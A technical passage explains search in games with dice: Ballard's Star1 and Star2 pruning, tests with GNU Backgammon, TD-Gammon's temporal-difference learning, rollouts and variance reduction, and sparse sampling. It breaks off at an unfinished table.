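Suppose a win in backgammon counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the best move found so far is worth 0.1. The program now examines another move, which is worth 0 after every roll. Once it has searched rolls with a total probability of q, the move could still be worth up to 1 − q, because the remaining rolls could all lead to wins. The program can therefore reject the move once q reaches 0.9. Even if it searches the most likely rolls first, this takes 18 of the 21 distinct rolls.

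Wider bounds make this worse. In backgammon, a win counts double if the loser hasn't taken off any checkers (a *gammon*), and triple in some extreme cases. If the bounds are −3 and 3, the upper bound in the example becomes 3 × (1 − q), and the program has to search 20 of the 21 rolls. Without any known bounds, it could never stop early. Alpha-beta in chess doesn't need known bounds, because refuting a move does not depend on the best score the game allows.

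Cutoffs come soonest when the program searches extreme outcomes first, but likely outcomes also carry more weight in the average. Ballard gives no general rule for balancing extremeness against likelihood and leaves the choice to each game's programmer.

### Star2: one reply to each roll

Star1 spends much of its time searching the opponent's replies. To evaluate a roll, it has to search all 20 or so replies to that roll unless a cutoff comes first. It uses the most extreme value for every roll it hasn't reached yet.

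Suppose Max has chosen a move and Min is about to roll. *Star2* begins by searching only one promising reply to each possible roll. Min would play this reply or a better one, so its value is an upper bound on what the roll is worth to Max. Ballard calls this step *probing*.

Take the node with three outcomes and the window [4, 5] again, and let Min have 20 replies to each outcome. The program probes one reply to each and finds values of 2, 5 and 4. The node is then worth at most (2 + 5 + 4)/3 = 3.67, which is below 4, so the program can reject Max's move after three leaves. If those replies are Min's best, Star1 needs at least 41 leaves for the same result: 20 for the first outcome, 20 for the second and one for the third.

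If probing does not produce a cutoff, Star2 continues like Star1, but uses the probe results instead of U for outcomes it has not yet fully searched. This tightens the windows and usually shortens the remaining search. Star2 may evaluate some leaves twice, though a transposition table can prevent some of this repetition.

Star2 still needs known bounds. During probing, it uses U as the upper bound for rolls it hasn't probed yet. Once it has probed them all, the node's upper bound no longer depends on U, but its lower bound still depends on L, because a single reply by Min doesn't establish how much Max is guaranteed to get. When Max replies, the roles of U and L are reversed.

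The method also relies on every outcome of a chance node leading to a decision by the same player. Backgammon meets this condition because the dice never decide whose turn it is after the game begins.

### How much Ballard saved

Ballard tested both procedures on artificial trees with N children at every node. A two-ply search of such a tree has N³ leaves when the first roll is known. For N = 20, that is 8,000 leaves, close to the 8,400 in backgammon. The random-order results are averages over 1,000 trees.

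| Two plies, N = 20 | Leaves searched | Share of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Star1, random order | 6,389 | 79.9% |
| Star1, best order | 5,560 | 69.5% |
| Star2, random order | 3,341 | 41.8% |
| Star2, best order | 677 | 8.5% |

For large N, Star1 searches about 72% of the leaves even in the best case, so the number it searches grows almost as fast as the full tree. Star2 needs only about 1.72 × N² leaves in its best case. It must search the best move in full, which takes N² leaves, and probe about 72% of the rolls for each of the other N − 1 moves, with one reply per roll, which adds roughly 0.72 × N².

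Ballard (1982), in *Search Procedures for Perfect Information Trees Containing Chance Nodes*, finds that with 20 moves and 20 outcomes, a two-ply Star2 search requires, in the best case, about 34 times as many leaves as a one-ply search, whereas a full-width search requires 400 times as many. Star2 in effect avoids most of the leaves that the dice add, but only if the program tries the best moves first and probes the best replies.

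On three-ply trees of the same kind, Star2 searched 12% of the leaves with random ordering and 5% with the best ordering. Ballard also tried probing several replies to each roll in turn before giving up. On 100 two-ply trees, this reduced the average share of leaves searched from 40.7% to 27.9% but required more bookkeeping.

These are counts of leaves in trees with invented values. Ballard did not test the procedures in a real game and warned that the figures were only a rough guide to backgammon.

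### Tests with GNU Backgammon

Programmers paid little attention to Star1 and Star2 for two decades. Hauk, Buro and Schaeffer published the first results from a real game in "*-Minimax Performance in Backgammon" (2004).

The searches used the neural networks of GNU Backgammon, a free program and one of the strongest available, as their evaluation function. The test set was 500 positions picked at random from the collection that GNU Backgammon's developers used for training. In every position, some opposing checkers still had to pass each other. Expectimax, Star1 and Star2 each searched all the positions on the same type of computer, with a 128-megabyte transposition table. For its probes, Star2 chose a reply that hit a blot if there was one, then a reply that placed two checkers together on a point, and otherwise the first reply on the list.

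Hauk and colleagues count each level of chance nodes as a level of depth, so their depths 1, 3 and 5 are one, two and three plies. GNU Backgammon itself calls the same searches "0-ply", "1-ply" and "2-ply". Hauk's thesis lists the average number of nodes:

| Plies | Depth in the paper | Expectimax | Star1 | Star2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 3 | 12,287 | 11,372 | 3,544 |
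| 3 | 5 | 6,478,981 | 5,297,752 | 526,042 |

The Expectimax trees are larger than the 8,400 and 3.5 million nodes given by the simple formula because the test positions had more moves than usual, with an average of 33 nodes for one ply. The standard deviation of 51 shows that a few positions had very many moves, and these raise the average even more for deeper trees.

At three plies, Star2 visited 8% of the nodes that Expectimax visited and took 21 seconds instead of 315. The saving ranged from about 75% to 95% in a sample of 25 positions. Star1 visited only 18% fewer nodes than Expectimax.

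Star2 did better in backgammon than on Ballard's randomly ordered trees, searching 29% of the nodes at two plies, compared with 42% on those trees, and 8% at three plies, compared with 12%. It did not reach Ballard's best case. With its simple rule for choosing replies, about two thirds of the probes succeeded, while Ballard's success rate never exceeded about 45%. Star1 did worse at two plies than on the random trees, probably in part because backgammon moves are often close in value, so almost every roll has to be searched before a cutoff is possible.

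Hauk's thesis also tested a simpler board game called Dice, played with one die on boards of different sizes. In four-ply searches, Star2 visited 34% of the nodes on a 5 × 5 board and only 4% on a 17 × 17 board. A successful probe saves more work when there are more replies to each roll.

The gain in depth is still modest. From two plies to three, the Expectimax tree grew by a factor of 527 and the Star2 tree by a factor of 148. If the same growth continued, a billion nodes would let Expectimax reach about 3.8 plies and Star2 about 4.5. Searching a fourth ply with Star2 would require about 78 million nodes and take about an hour at the speed of the 2004 experiments.

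Even a three-ply search may not have been practical in 2004. The paper's abstract says that Star2 allows three plies instead of two under tournament conditions, but the text says that 21 seconds per search would probably be too slow. At a million evaluations per second, the same search would take about half a second.

### Did deeper search win more games?

Hauk and colleagues then had GNU Backgammon play against itself at different search depths, with the same evaluation function on both sides. The two players played each sequence of dice twice, switching places for the second game, which removed much of the luck. The games had no doubling of stakes, and every win counted as one point.

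They tested Star2 and the program's own search, which covers all 21 rolls but usually keeps only the reply that seems best at first sight. With 20 moves per roll, this pruning reduces a three-ply tree from 3.5 million leaves to at most about 185,000, but it can discard the right reply. The table gives the percentage of games won by the side that searched deeper.

| Search method | 2 plies against 1 | 3 plies against 1 | 3 plies against 2 |
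|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Backgammon's own search | 50.9 | 51.8 | 51.6 |
| Star2 | 50.6 | 51.6 | 52.5 |
| Star2, small errors added | 55.5 | 54.7 | 51.6 |
| Star2, larger errors added | 59.0 | 64.2 | 53.4 |

Without added errors, searching two more plies won fewer than 2 extra games in 100. This effect is probably real. Each pairing in the first row consisted of 18,000 games, which gives a standard error of at most about 0.4 percentage points, so 51.8% is well above an even score. It is equivalent to a lead of about 12 Elo points. Star2 gained no more than the faster selective search, so these results give no evidence that searching every reply was worth the extra time.

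According to the paper, good checker play (choosing moves, as opposed to making decisions about the stakes) does not require deep search when the evaluation function is this good. Searches of different depths nearly always chose the same move.

Luck alone cannot explain the result. Hauk and colleagues note that a lucky roll often cancels the benefit of a better move, which keeps winning percentages close to 50. But the dice were just as random in the last two rows of the table, where the program imitated a weaker player by adding an error to each evaluation, always the same error for the same position. With the larger errors, a three-ply search beat a one-ply search in 64% of games. Searching every roll can therefore greatly improve backgammon play when the evaluation function is inaccurate.

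The sizes of these gains are less certain than their direction. The paper reports 4,000 games for each Star2 pairing, but tables in Hauk's thesis give the same percentages with between 200 and 2,000 games. Artificial errors may also be unusually easy for a search to correct. If the errors after different rolls are independent, averaging over the 21 rolls shrinks them to about 23% of their original size. But a real evaluation function tends to misjudge similar positions in the same way, and averaging does not remove shared errors.

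The game Dice offers a comparison without artificial errors. The evaluation function simply counted pairs on the board. With four in a row as the goal on a 7 × 7 board, a three-ply search beat a one-ply search in 63.5% of 18,000 games, but a four-ply search beat a three-ply search only 50.5% of the time. In this game, too, deeper search helped up to a certain depth despite the dice rolls.

GNU Backgammon's networks needed so little search during play partly because they had been trained on the results of deeper searches. The developers first trained them through self-play, as in the earlier program TD-Gammon. They then assembled more than 110,000 positions, many of them chosen because a one-ply and a three-ply search had selected different moves. For each position, the program searched the 20 most promising moves three plies deep, kept the best five and played them out to the end many times.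 The developers trained the networks on the results so that a one-ply search would produce results closer to those of a three-ply search.

Deeper search added little mostly because it was not needed, at least for choosing moves. The agreement between depths does not prove that the play was perfect, because all the searches used the same networks, and a misjudgment that affects a whole group of similar positions could go unnoticed through three plies. Hauk and colleagues suggest that deeper search might help more from starting positions unrelated to the networks' training.

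They saw more promise in the *doubling cube*, which lets a player offer to double the stakes. The opponent must then accept or give up the game. To choose a move, a player only has to rank the options correctly, but a doubling decision depends on the actual chance of winning. Berliner's rule of thumb was that a player with a 75% chance can double and force the opponent to resign.

The networks were less reliable on this point. Over 3,200 moves, values from a two-ply search averaged 0.028 points lower than those from a one-ply search, while the three-ply average was within 0.002 of the one-ply average. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a shift of 0.028 equals 1.4 percentage points in the chance of winning. A shift that affects all moves equally does not change which one is best, but it can change a close decision about whether to double.

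## Backgammon: learned evaluation and positions played out to the end

A one-ply search was enough for BKG because Berliner had written much backgammon knowledge into its evaluation function. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, learned its evaluation function by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains that the program uses its computing power for training before the game, whereas chess programs use theirs for deep search during play.

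The evaluation function is a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers called *weights*. It takes a description of the position, processes it in a layer of *hidden units*, and returns each side's chances of a normal win and of a gammon. These chances determine the position's *equity*, the number of points a player wins or loses from it on average.

The first version of TD-Gammon received only a plain description of the board. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, lists its 198 input numbers. For each point on the board, four numbers per player show whether that player has one checker there (a blot), two, three or more. The other six numbers give each player's checkers waiting to re-enter, each player's checkers already off the board, and whose turn it is. Nothing in the input indicates that blots are dangerous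 or that blocking is useful.

### Temporal-difference learning

The only certain information in self-play is the result, which comes after 50 to 60 turns of normal play and doesn't show which moves were good. *Temporal-difference learning* addresses this by comparing each estimate of the winning chances with the next. If the network gives White a 50% chance of winning and then, one turn later, a 70% chance, the earlier estimate was probably too low, so the program adjusts the network's weights to raise it a little.

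TD-Gammon changed its weights after every turn by this rule:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × [∇Y(t) + λ × ∇Y(t−1) + λ² × ∇Y(t−2) + … + λ^(t−1) × ∇Y(1)]

- w(t) is the list of weights at turn t.
- Y(t) is the network's estimate for the position at turn t. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of Y(t+1).
- α is the learning rate, a small constant that keeps each change small.
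- ∇Y(t) is the gradient. For each weight, it gives the rate at which the estimate rises as that weight rises.
- λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far a correction reaches back. If it is 0, only the latest estimate changes. If it is 1, the correction reaches every earlier estimate at full strength.

Suppose a game passes through three positions, which the network rates at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, and ends in a win worth 1. Let α be 0.1 and λ be 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each position have a single weight of its own, equal to its estimate.

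1. The estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7, a difference of 0.2. The first position goes up by 0.02, to 0.52.
2. The estimate falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The second position goes down by 0.03, to 0.67, and the first by half as much, to 0.505.
3. The game ends in a win, which is 0.6 better than the last estimate. The third position goes up by 0.06, to 0.46, the second by 0.03, to 0.70, and the first by 0.015, to 0.52.

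In the real network, all positions share the same weights, so correcting the estimate for one position also changes the estimates for similar positions that have never come up. Backgammon has more than 10^20 positions, too many for any program to learn one at a time.

The rule also averages over the dice without listing the rolls. Suppose the estimates v₁, v₂, … follow a position with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, and Y is the position's current estimate. If λ is 0, the average correction is proportional to p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … − Y. This is zero only when Y equals the probability-weighted average of the later estimates, which is what expectiminimax computes at a chance node. Each training game supplies one roll at a time, and over many games the more likely rolls influence the estimate more often.

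### Choosing a move

After rolling, TD-Gammon lists the 20 or so legal moves and estimates the equity of each *afterstate*, the position after the move but before the opponent rolls. It then plays the move with the highest estimate. It doesn't need to search the opponent's rolls, because the estimates already reflect how similar positions turned out on average over the rolls in training. Computing that average explicitly with a full two-ply search would take 8,400 evaluations instead of 20.

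Versions 2.0 and 2.1 added a selective two-ply search. They ranked the moves as before and kept the best four or five. For each of these, they used one-ply evaluation to find the opponent's best reply to each of the 21 rolls, then averaged the results. At 20 replies per roll, this takes 1,680 to 2,100 extra evaluations, between a fifth and a quarter of a full two-ply search. Training still used one-ply search.

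### Results against experts

The network, with 40 hidden units and the plain board description as input, played about as well as Neurogammon after 200,000 games of self-play. Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, had learned from recorded expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Tesauro then created TD-Gammon 1.0 by adding Neurogammon's hand-written features, such as the strength of a blockade, to the input, so the versions that played experts used some human knowledge.

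| Version | Training games | Search | Main opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | 1 ply | Robertie, Magriel, Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | 2 plies | several leading players | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | 2 plies | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | 3 plies | Kazaros | 20 | +6 | +0.30 |

Bill Robertie and Paul Magriel were former world champions. In the 40-game session, Robertie trailed until the last game and finished one point ahead.

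These matches were too short to rank the versions. If the result of a game has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average over 40 games has a standard error of 0.16 points, and the doubling cube makes this error larger. Version 2.1 could have been somewhat better or worse than Robertie.

The experts' analysis of individual moves is better evidence of playing strength. Robertie estimated that TD-Gammon 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game against world-class players, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for BKG and 0.66 for the best earlier commercial program. TD-Gammon 1.0 and BKG both searched one ply, so TD-Gammon's advantage came from its evaluation function. Robertie estimated that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans.

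Kit Woolsey, another leading player, studied dozens of the program's games and found its judgment in complex positions far better than his own. The program was weaker in technical positions that a human can calculate, such as those where a player must bring the last checkers home past a point the opponent still holds. Woolsey noted that chess computers had the opposite strengths.

Tesauro expected a third ply to eliminate many of these technical errors in the endgame. Backgammon writers already used three-ply analysis to find the best move in some endgame positions. Version 3.0 added a selective three-ply search, but 20 games are too few to show how much it helped. According to *Applications and Case Studies*, Tesauro later compared version 3.1 with top human players over many decisions and found that the program had a "lopsided advantage" in moving checkers and a "slight edge" in doubling.

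### Why large errors often cancel

TD-Gammon's equity estimates were often wrong by 0.1 points or more, and expert play requires much finer distinctions. If the best two moves differed by 0.01 points, and the network's errors on them were independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would choose the better one only 53% of the time.

According to Tesauro, the program plays well because the network's errors are correlated. All the candidate moves start from the same position and shift only a few checkers, so they lead to similar positions, which the network misjudges by similar amounts. If two moves are really worth 0.12 and 0.11, and the network overrates them by 0.100 and 0.102, it rates them at 0.220 and 0.212 and still picks the better one.

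This also helps explain why GNU Backgammon gained so little from deeper search. Averaging over rolls does not remove shared errors, but these seldom change which move comes out best. They can still affect doubling decisions, which TD-Gammon's training did not cover. For these, TD-Gammon put its equity estimates into a formula from the 1970s, and Robertie found minor errors in the results.

### How dice help a program learn

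Dice make a search tree larger, but Tesauro gives three reasons why they make an evaluation function easier to learn.

In backgammon, the dice help a program learn from self-play, partly by leading it into positions it would not have chosen. A program that plays itself at a deterministic game may repeat a narrow range of positions and develop a bad strategy that works only against itself, a problem researchers had found in checkers and Go.

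Backgammon games also always end, even when an untrained network plays both sides at random. In a deterministic game, two random players can repeat positions forever, leaving the program with no result to learn from. In backgammon, checkers move backwards only when the opponent hits them, and the dice eventually break any deadlock. Even the first training games finished, though they often took hundreds or thousands of turns.

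Finally, a small change in a backgammon position usually makes only a small change in the chance of winning, which a network can approximate more easily than the abrupt changes in chess. Under perfect play, every chess position is a win, a loss or a draw, and moving one pawn can turn one into another. In its first few thousand games, TD-Gammon learned simple rules, such as that blots are bad and blocked points are good. Each rule adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of where the other checkers are, and Tesauro found that an evaluation function built from such rules already played better than a typical human beginner. He doubted that an equally simple function would work in chess or Go, where a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it.

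Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested how much of TD-Gammon's success was due to the game itself. Their program did not use temporal-difference learning. It started with a network whose weights were all zero. In each round, it made a copy with small random changes and had the two play a few games, using each sequence of dice rolls twice with the sides reversed. If the copy won clearly, the program moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences.

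Pollack and Blair concluded that temporal-difference learning had helped TD-Gammon but was not essential, and that the nature of backgammon and self-play mattered more. They also argued that randomness alone is not enough, since Monopoly has dice too but an early lead tends to grow. In backgammon, one roll can reverse the lead until the two sides have passed each other, so a weak network still wins some games against a stronger one and the games stay informative. Their experiment helps explain how self-play can get started with a very crude method. It is less useful for explaining how TD-Gammon reached expert level, because their own program lost 60% of its games to Pubeval and was far from that level.

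AlphaZero later showed in chess and Go that self-play can work without dice, but it needed much more computation. TD-Gammon 2.1 trained on 1.5 million games, or about 1.7 billion position evaluations at 55 turns per game and 20 moves per turn. AlphaZero needed 2.3 trillion evaluations to overtake Stockfish at chess. The comparison is rough because the two programs trained in different ways and AlphaZero had to beat a much stronger opponent.

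### Playing a position to the end

A network that evaluates 20 afterstates can still rank the wrong move first. To check the ranking, a computer can run thousands of rollouts for each candidate move and compare the average results.

The method changed how experts play some opening rolls. For 30 years, nearly every expert who opened with a 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had placed a blot where the opponent was likely to hit it, because the position was strong if the opponent missed. TD-Gammon's rollouts rated this play below a quieter move with one of the back checkers. A few top players tried the quieter move and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 nearly all experts had switched.

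The work required is the number of candidate moves times the number of rollouts per candidate times the number of turns per rollout, regardless of how many dice rolls are possible each turn. A game that is half over has about 25 turns left. Playing it out 10,000 times takes 250,000 turns for each candidate, whereas a full-width search of 25 plies would have about 10^64 leaves.

The dice limit the accuracy of rollouts. If the result of one game has a standard deviation of σ, the average of N rollouts has a standard error of σ/√N. When games are won or lost by 1 point, σ is about 1 point, so a standard error of 0.01 requires 1/0.01² = 10,000 rollouts, and 0.001 requires a million. If a quarter of the games end in gammons, σ rises to about 1.3, and an error of 0.01 requires 17,500 rollouts.

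Comparing two moves is harder still, since both averages are uncertain. With 10,000 independent rollouts each and σ = 1, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.014. If one move is truly better by 0.01, it has the higher rollout average only about 76% of the time. Each move needs 80,000 rollouts for a difference of 0.01 to equal two standard errors.

### Tesauro and Galperin's experiment

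Rollouts were normally used to analyze games afterwards, and one decision took several hours on the computers of the time. In 1996, Tesauro and Galperin used them to choose moves during the game in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*. They estimated that a single decision among 20 candidate moves, with 10,000 or more rollouts each, would require hundreds of thousands of simulated games.

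Their program reduced this by checking the averages as the rollouts proceeded. It dropped a move once that move was very unlikely to be the best, and it stopped when the remaining moves were too close for the choice to matter much. This left several tens of thousands of games. Each game lasted 25 to 30 turns, so the program had to make about a million simulated move choices for every real one. Tournament players take about 10 seconds per move, and to match that pace the computer had to make 100,000 choices a second.

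Rollouts are easy to divide among processors because each game is independent. Tesauro and Galperin used IBM's SP1 and SP2 supercomputers, usually with 16 to 32 processors. They called the policies that chose moves inside the rollouts *base players*, and the simplest took 0.2 milliseconds to choose a move. With 32 processors at 90% efficiency, it could choose about 144,000 moves a second.

The base players differed widely in strength. One moved at random, and three were networks without hidden units, trained on expert moves. Lin-1 took only the board as input, Lin-2 was Lin-1 with random errors added to its evaluations, and Lin-3 had a few extra features related to the risk of a hit. The next table shows their average points per game against TD-Gammon 2.1 searching one ply.

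| Base player | Alone | With rollouts | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin-1 | −0.52 | −0.01 | 5 seconds |
| Lin-2 | −0.65 | −0.02 | 5 seconds |
| Lin-3 | −0.32 | +0.04 | 10 seconds |

Rollouts raised Lin-2 from about the level of a human beginner to that of an advanced player. Each figure with rollouts comes from 5,000 games and has a standard error of about 0.02, so the first two can't be distinguished from an even score. Tesauro and Galperin call the third player clearly better than TD-Gammon, though its lead is only two standard errors.

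These matches were slow. At 10 seconds per move, 5,000 games took about 350 hours on 32 processors. Tesauro and Galperin therefore also used about 800 test positions in which TD-Gammon had already rolled out every legal move. They measured how many points a player's choices lost on average compared with the best move.

TD-Gammon's networks were at least 100 times slower than the simple ones, too slow to play games out to the end. With these networks, the program used *truncated rollouts*, which stop after a few turns and take the network's estimate of the position reached. Each rollout is shorter, and fewer are needed because the results vary less with fewer dice rolls and a graded final estimate. Tesauro and Galperin put the speed-up at tenfold or more.

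| Base player | Rollouts | Loss alone | Loss with rollouts | Reduction | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | complete | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 times | – |
| Lin-2 | complete | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 times | – |
| Lin-1 | complete | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 times | – |
| Lin-3 | complete | 0.0291 | 0.0075 | 3.9 times | – |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 11 turns, thorough | 0.0152 | 0.0032 | 4.8 times | 25 seconds |
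| Network with 10 hidden units | 11 turns, quick | 0.0152 | 0.0043 | 3.5 times | 9 seconds |
| TD-Gammon 2.1, one ply | 7 turns, thorough | 0.0120 | 0.0018 | 6.6 times | 65 seconds |
| TD-Gammon 2.1, one ply | 7 turns, quick | 0.0120 | 0.0027 | 4.5 times | 18 seconds |

On the same test, TD-Gammon's two-ply search lost 0.0084 points per move, 30% less than its one-ply search. Truncated rollouts reduced the loss by 78% or more. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006, which suggests that with these rollouts the program played better than any human.

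The last two rows probably overstate the improvement, because the same network chose the moves and produced the rollouts used to grade them. The smaller network's results avoid the most direct form of this problem. Its quick version lost less than the best humans are estimated to lose and took 9 seconds per move, within the time limit Tesauro and Galperin had set.

### What a rollout cannot correct

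As with the robot car, more rollouts cannot make up for a poor policy inside them. Let V_P(x, a) be the average result of making move a in position x when both sides then follow the base player's policy, P. The program plays the move with the highest V_P(x, a). In theory, choosing this way in every position gives a better policy than P, unless P is already the best possible. But V_P(x, a) can differ from the move's value under best play.

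Even with its games played to the end, the random player lost 0.131 points per move, about twice as much as Lin-2 lost without rollouts. Random play after a good move wastes most of the advantage that the move creates, so averaging the results does little to identify the best move.

Tesauro reports that rollouts by programs of only intermediate strength were reliable for choosing moves in most ordinary positions without too much contact between the sides. Both sides play with the same weaknesses, and many of the resulting errors probably affect all the candidate moves. The rollouts were less reliable for doubling decisions.

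One remedy is to train a new network on rollout results, then use it as the policy for better rollouts. Tesauro and Galperin proposed such training, and GNU Backgammon's developers trained their network in much the same way. Another remedy is to have the players inside the rollouts search a few plies ahead, which slows every simulated turn.

### How current programs combine search and rollouts

Modern backgammon programs evaluate most moves with a search of a few plies and keep rollouts for decisions worth more time. These rollouts need far fewer games than the basic formula implies, mainly because of *variance reduction*.

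Before each roll inside a rollout, the program calculates the position's average equity over all 21 rolls. After the roll, it subtracts this average from the equity for the actual roll and counts the difference as luck. If the average was 0.10 and a double 6 raises the equity to 0.60, the player had 0.50 points of luck. The program adds up the luck for the whole game, counting the opponent's as negative, and subtracts the total from the result. A win worth 1 with 0.85 points of luck then counts as 0.15, and a loss worth −1 with 1.12 points of bad luck counts as 0.12. The correction reduces the difference between these two results from 2 points to 0.03.

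Luck averages out to zero over all rolls, even when the network's estimates are poor, so the correction does not favour either side. Poor estimates only make the correction less effective. It requires the value of every possible roll at every turn, which is a shallow full-width search. According to the GNU Backgammon manual, the program applies the correction automatically whenever its players look ahead, because looking ahead already produces these values.

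David Montgomery wrote in 2000 that 100 games with variance reduction might be as accurate as 2,500 without it, according to the summary in Backgammon Galore's *Backgammon Articles*. That would be like cutting the standard deviation from 1 point to 0.2, so reducing the error to 0.01 points would take 400 games instead of 10,000.

Programs also spread the first rolls evenly across rollouts. As an article on Backgammon Galore explains, 36 rollouts can each start with a different one of the 36 ways two dice can land, and 1,296 rollouts can cover every combination of the first two rolls. This removes the luck from those rolls. GNU Backgammon can stop a rollout early and use an estimate, as Tesauro and Galperin did, or stop when the position appears in its endgame database, which gives the exact chance of winning.

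With these methods, rollouts of 1,296 games have become common, and programs use the time saved to play each game better. In *Answers to Chow's Checkerplay Challenge #3*, Chow published rollouts of this length by the program Extreme Gammon (XG), with a three-ply search for every checker move. Each candidate move took between 45 and 63 minutes, with margins of error of 0.012 to 0.024 points.

Backgammon Galaxy, a company that runs a playing site, compared search depths with rollouts on 1,721 positions in which its users had made serious mistakes. The table below shows each program's average error in equity, measured against the other program's rollouts because a program's estimates tend to be closer to its own. GNU Backgammon's "0-ply" again appears as one ply.

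| Method | GNU Backgammon | XG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | 0.085 | 0.072 |
| 2 plies | 0.065 | 0.053 |
| 3 plies | 0.052 | 0.042 |
| 4 plies | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| 5 plies | 0.043 | – |
| 1,296 rollouts | 0.017 | 0.017 |

Each extra ply helps less than the one before. The fifth ply reduced GNU Backgammon's error by only 5%, while the company's faster rollout settings for the same program lowered the error to 0.034 and 0.028. The test measures equity, so the differences in actual move choices are probably smaller.

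The two programs' full rollouts still disagree by 0.017 points on average. More games would reduce the part of this due to sampling error, but not the part due to differences in how the programs play and evaluate positions.

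## Sampling a few outcomes instead of all of them

Rollouts avoid averaging over every outcome, but a fixed policy chooses their moves. A tree search can keep its decision nodes and still avoid this work by averaging over a few randomly drawn outcomes at each chance node.

### How many samples one chance node needs

Take a chance node whose outcomes have values between −1 and 1. The program draws c outcomes according to their probabilities, allowing repeats, and averages their values. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often this average is far from the true one. In the form that Lanctot and colleagues use, the probability of an error of λ or more is at most

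2 × exp(−λ² × c / 2).

For 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05, so c must be at least 2 × ln 40 / λ². An error of 0.1 requires 738 samples. The number of outcomes, n, does not appear in the formula, so 738 samples are enough whether there are 21 outcomes or a million.

With a million equally likely outcomes, 738 draws miss more than 99.9% of them. This does little harm because the program needs only the average.

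Greater accuracy requires many more samples, and an error of 0.01 takes 73,778. Adding more moves increases the number of samples per move much less. To estimate the values of 20 moves all to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, a program needs 1,337 samples per move.

In backgammon, taking 738 samples would be wasteful because 21 evaluations give the exact average. Hoeffding's inequality requires that many because it covers the worst case, in which half the outcomes are worth 1 and half are worth −1. If the values have a standard deviation of only 0.2, about 16 samples give an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. Sampling can therefore save work even when n is fairly small, but so few samples don't guarantee this accuracy in every game.

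### Sparse sampling

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) extended this argument from one chance node to a whole tree. Its algorithm needs only a simulator, not a table of probabilities. The simulator takes a state and an action and returns the reward and a randomly drawn next state.

Rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a *discount factor* γ, which is less than 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts about 35% as much.

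To choose among k actions while looking H steps ahead, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For each action, it runs the simulator C times, which gives k × C next states.
2. It estimates the value of each next state by applying the same procedure with one step fewer. When no steps are left, the value is 0.
3. For each action, it averages the values of the C next states, multiplies the result by γ and adds the immediate reward.
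4. It takes the highest of the k results as the value of the state. At the root, it plays the action with that result.

This is expectimax on a sampled tree. Suppose the robot car from the first section is cool with two steps left, C is 3, and γ is 1. Driving slow always leaves the car cool, so its estimate is exactly 3. Driving fast earns 2 points and leads to three sampled states, each worth 2 more points if the car is cool or 1 if it is warm. Seven times in eight, at least one sample is cool, so the estimate for driving fast is above 3 and the algorithm finds the right action.

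It makes 6 + 36 = 42 simulator calls, while the full tree has only 12 branches because each of the car's actions has at most two outcomes. Sampling saves work only if C is smaller than the number of outcomes.

The algorithm also needs more than one sample per action. One outcome per turn is enough in a rollout because a rollout doesn't involve choosing between estimates. A search takes the highest estimate, which favours moves that were lucky in the sample. Suppose two moves each lead to a win (1) or a loss (−1) with equal probability, so both are worth 0. With one sample per move, at least one sample is a win three times out of four, so the estimated value of the decision averages 0.5. With 25 samples per move, it averages about 0.11.

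### What the guarantee costs

Kearns and colleagues proved that the algorithm's policy is worth at most ε less than the best policy, from every state, if C and H are large enough. With V_max = R_max / (1 − γ), the largest possible total reward, and λ = ε × (1 − γ)² / 4, they set

- H = log(λ / V_max) / log γ, rounded up;
- C = (V_max² / λ²) × [2H × ln(k × H × V_max² / λ²) + ln(R_max / λ)].

The running time is proportional to (k × C)^H. It doesn't depend on the number of states, so the result holds even for problems with infinitely many states.

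The numbers are enormous even for a small problem with two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a permitted error of 1. The total discounted reward can be as high as 10, so an error of 1 is lenient.

- V_max is 10, and λ is 1 × 0.1² / 4 = 0.0025.
- H is log(0.00025) / log(0.9) = 78.7, which rounds up to 79.
- V_max² / λ² is 16 million, and the expression in square brackets is about 3,427, so C is about 5.5 × 10^10.
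- The tree has about (1.1 × 10^11)^79, or 10^872, leaves.

A full search of the same depth would be larger than the sampled search only if each action had more than 55 billion outcomes. The theorem shows that the number of outcomes need not matter, but nobody could run the algorithm with these settings.

Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the work. Rewards far from the root count for less, so the program can draw fewer samples there. If it uses γ^(2i) × C samples at depth i, the running time falls to roughly its square root when the allowed error is small. In the example, this reduces the tree to about 10^590 leaves, still far too many. The program can also estimate the value of each leaf with an evaluation function instead of setting it to zero, or search each state only once per level when several samples lead to it.

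In practice, a program can take only a few samples and give up the guarantee. The next table shows how deep a search of a billion leaves then reaches with 20 possible moves per turn.

| Outcomes searched per chance node | Branches per ply | Plies for a billion leaves |
|---|---|---|
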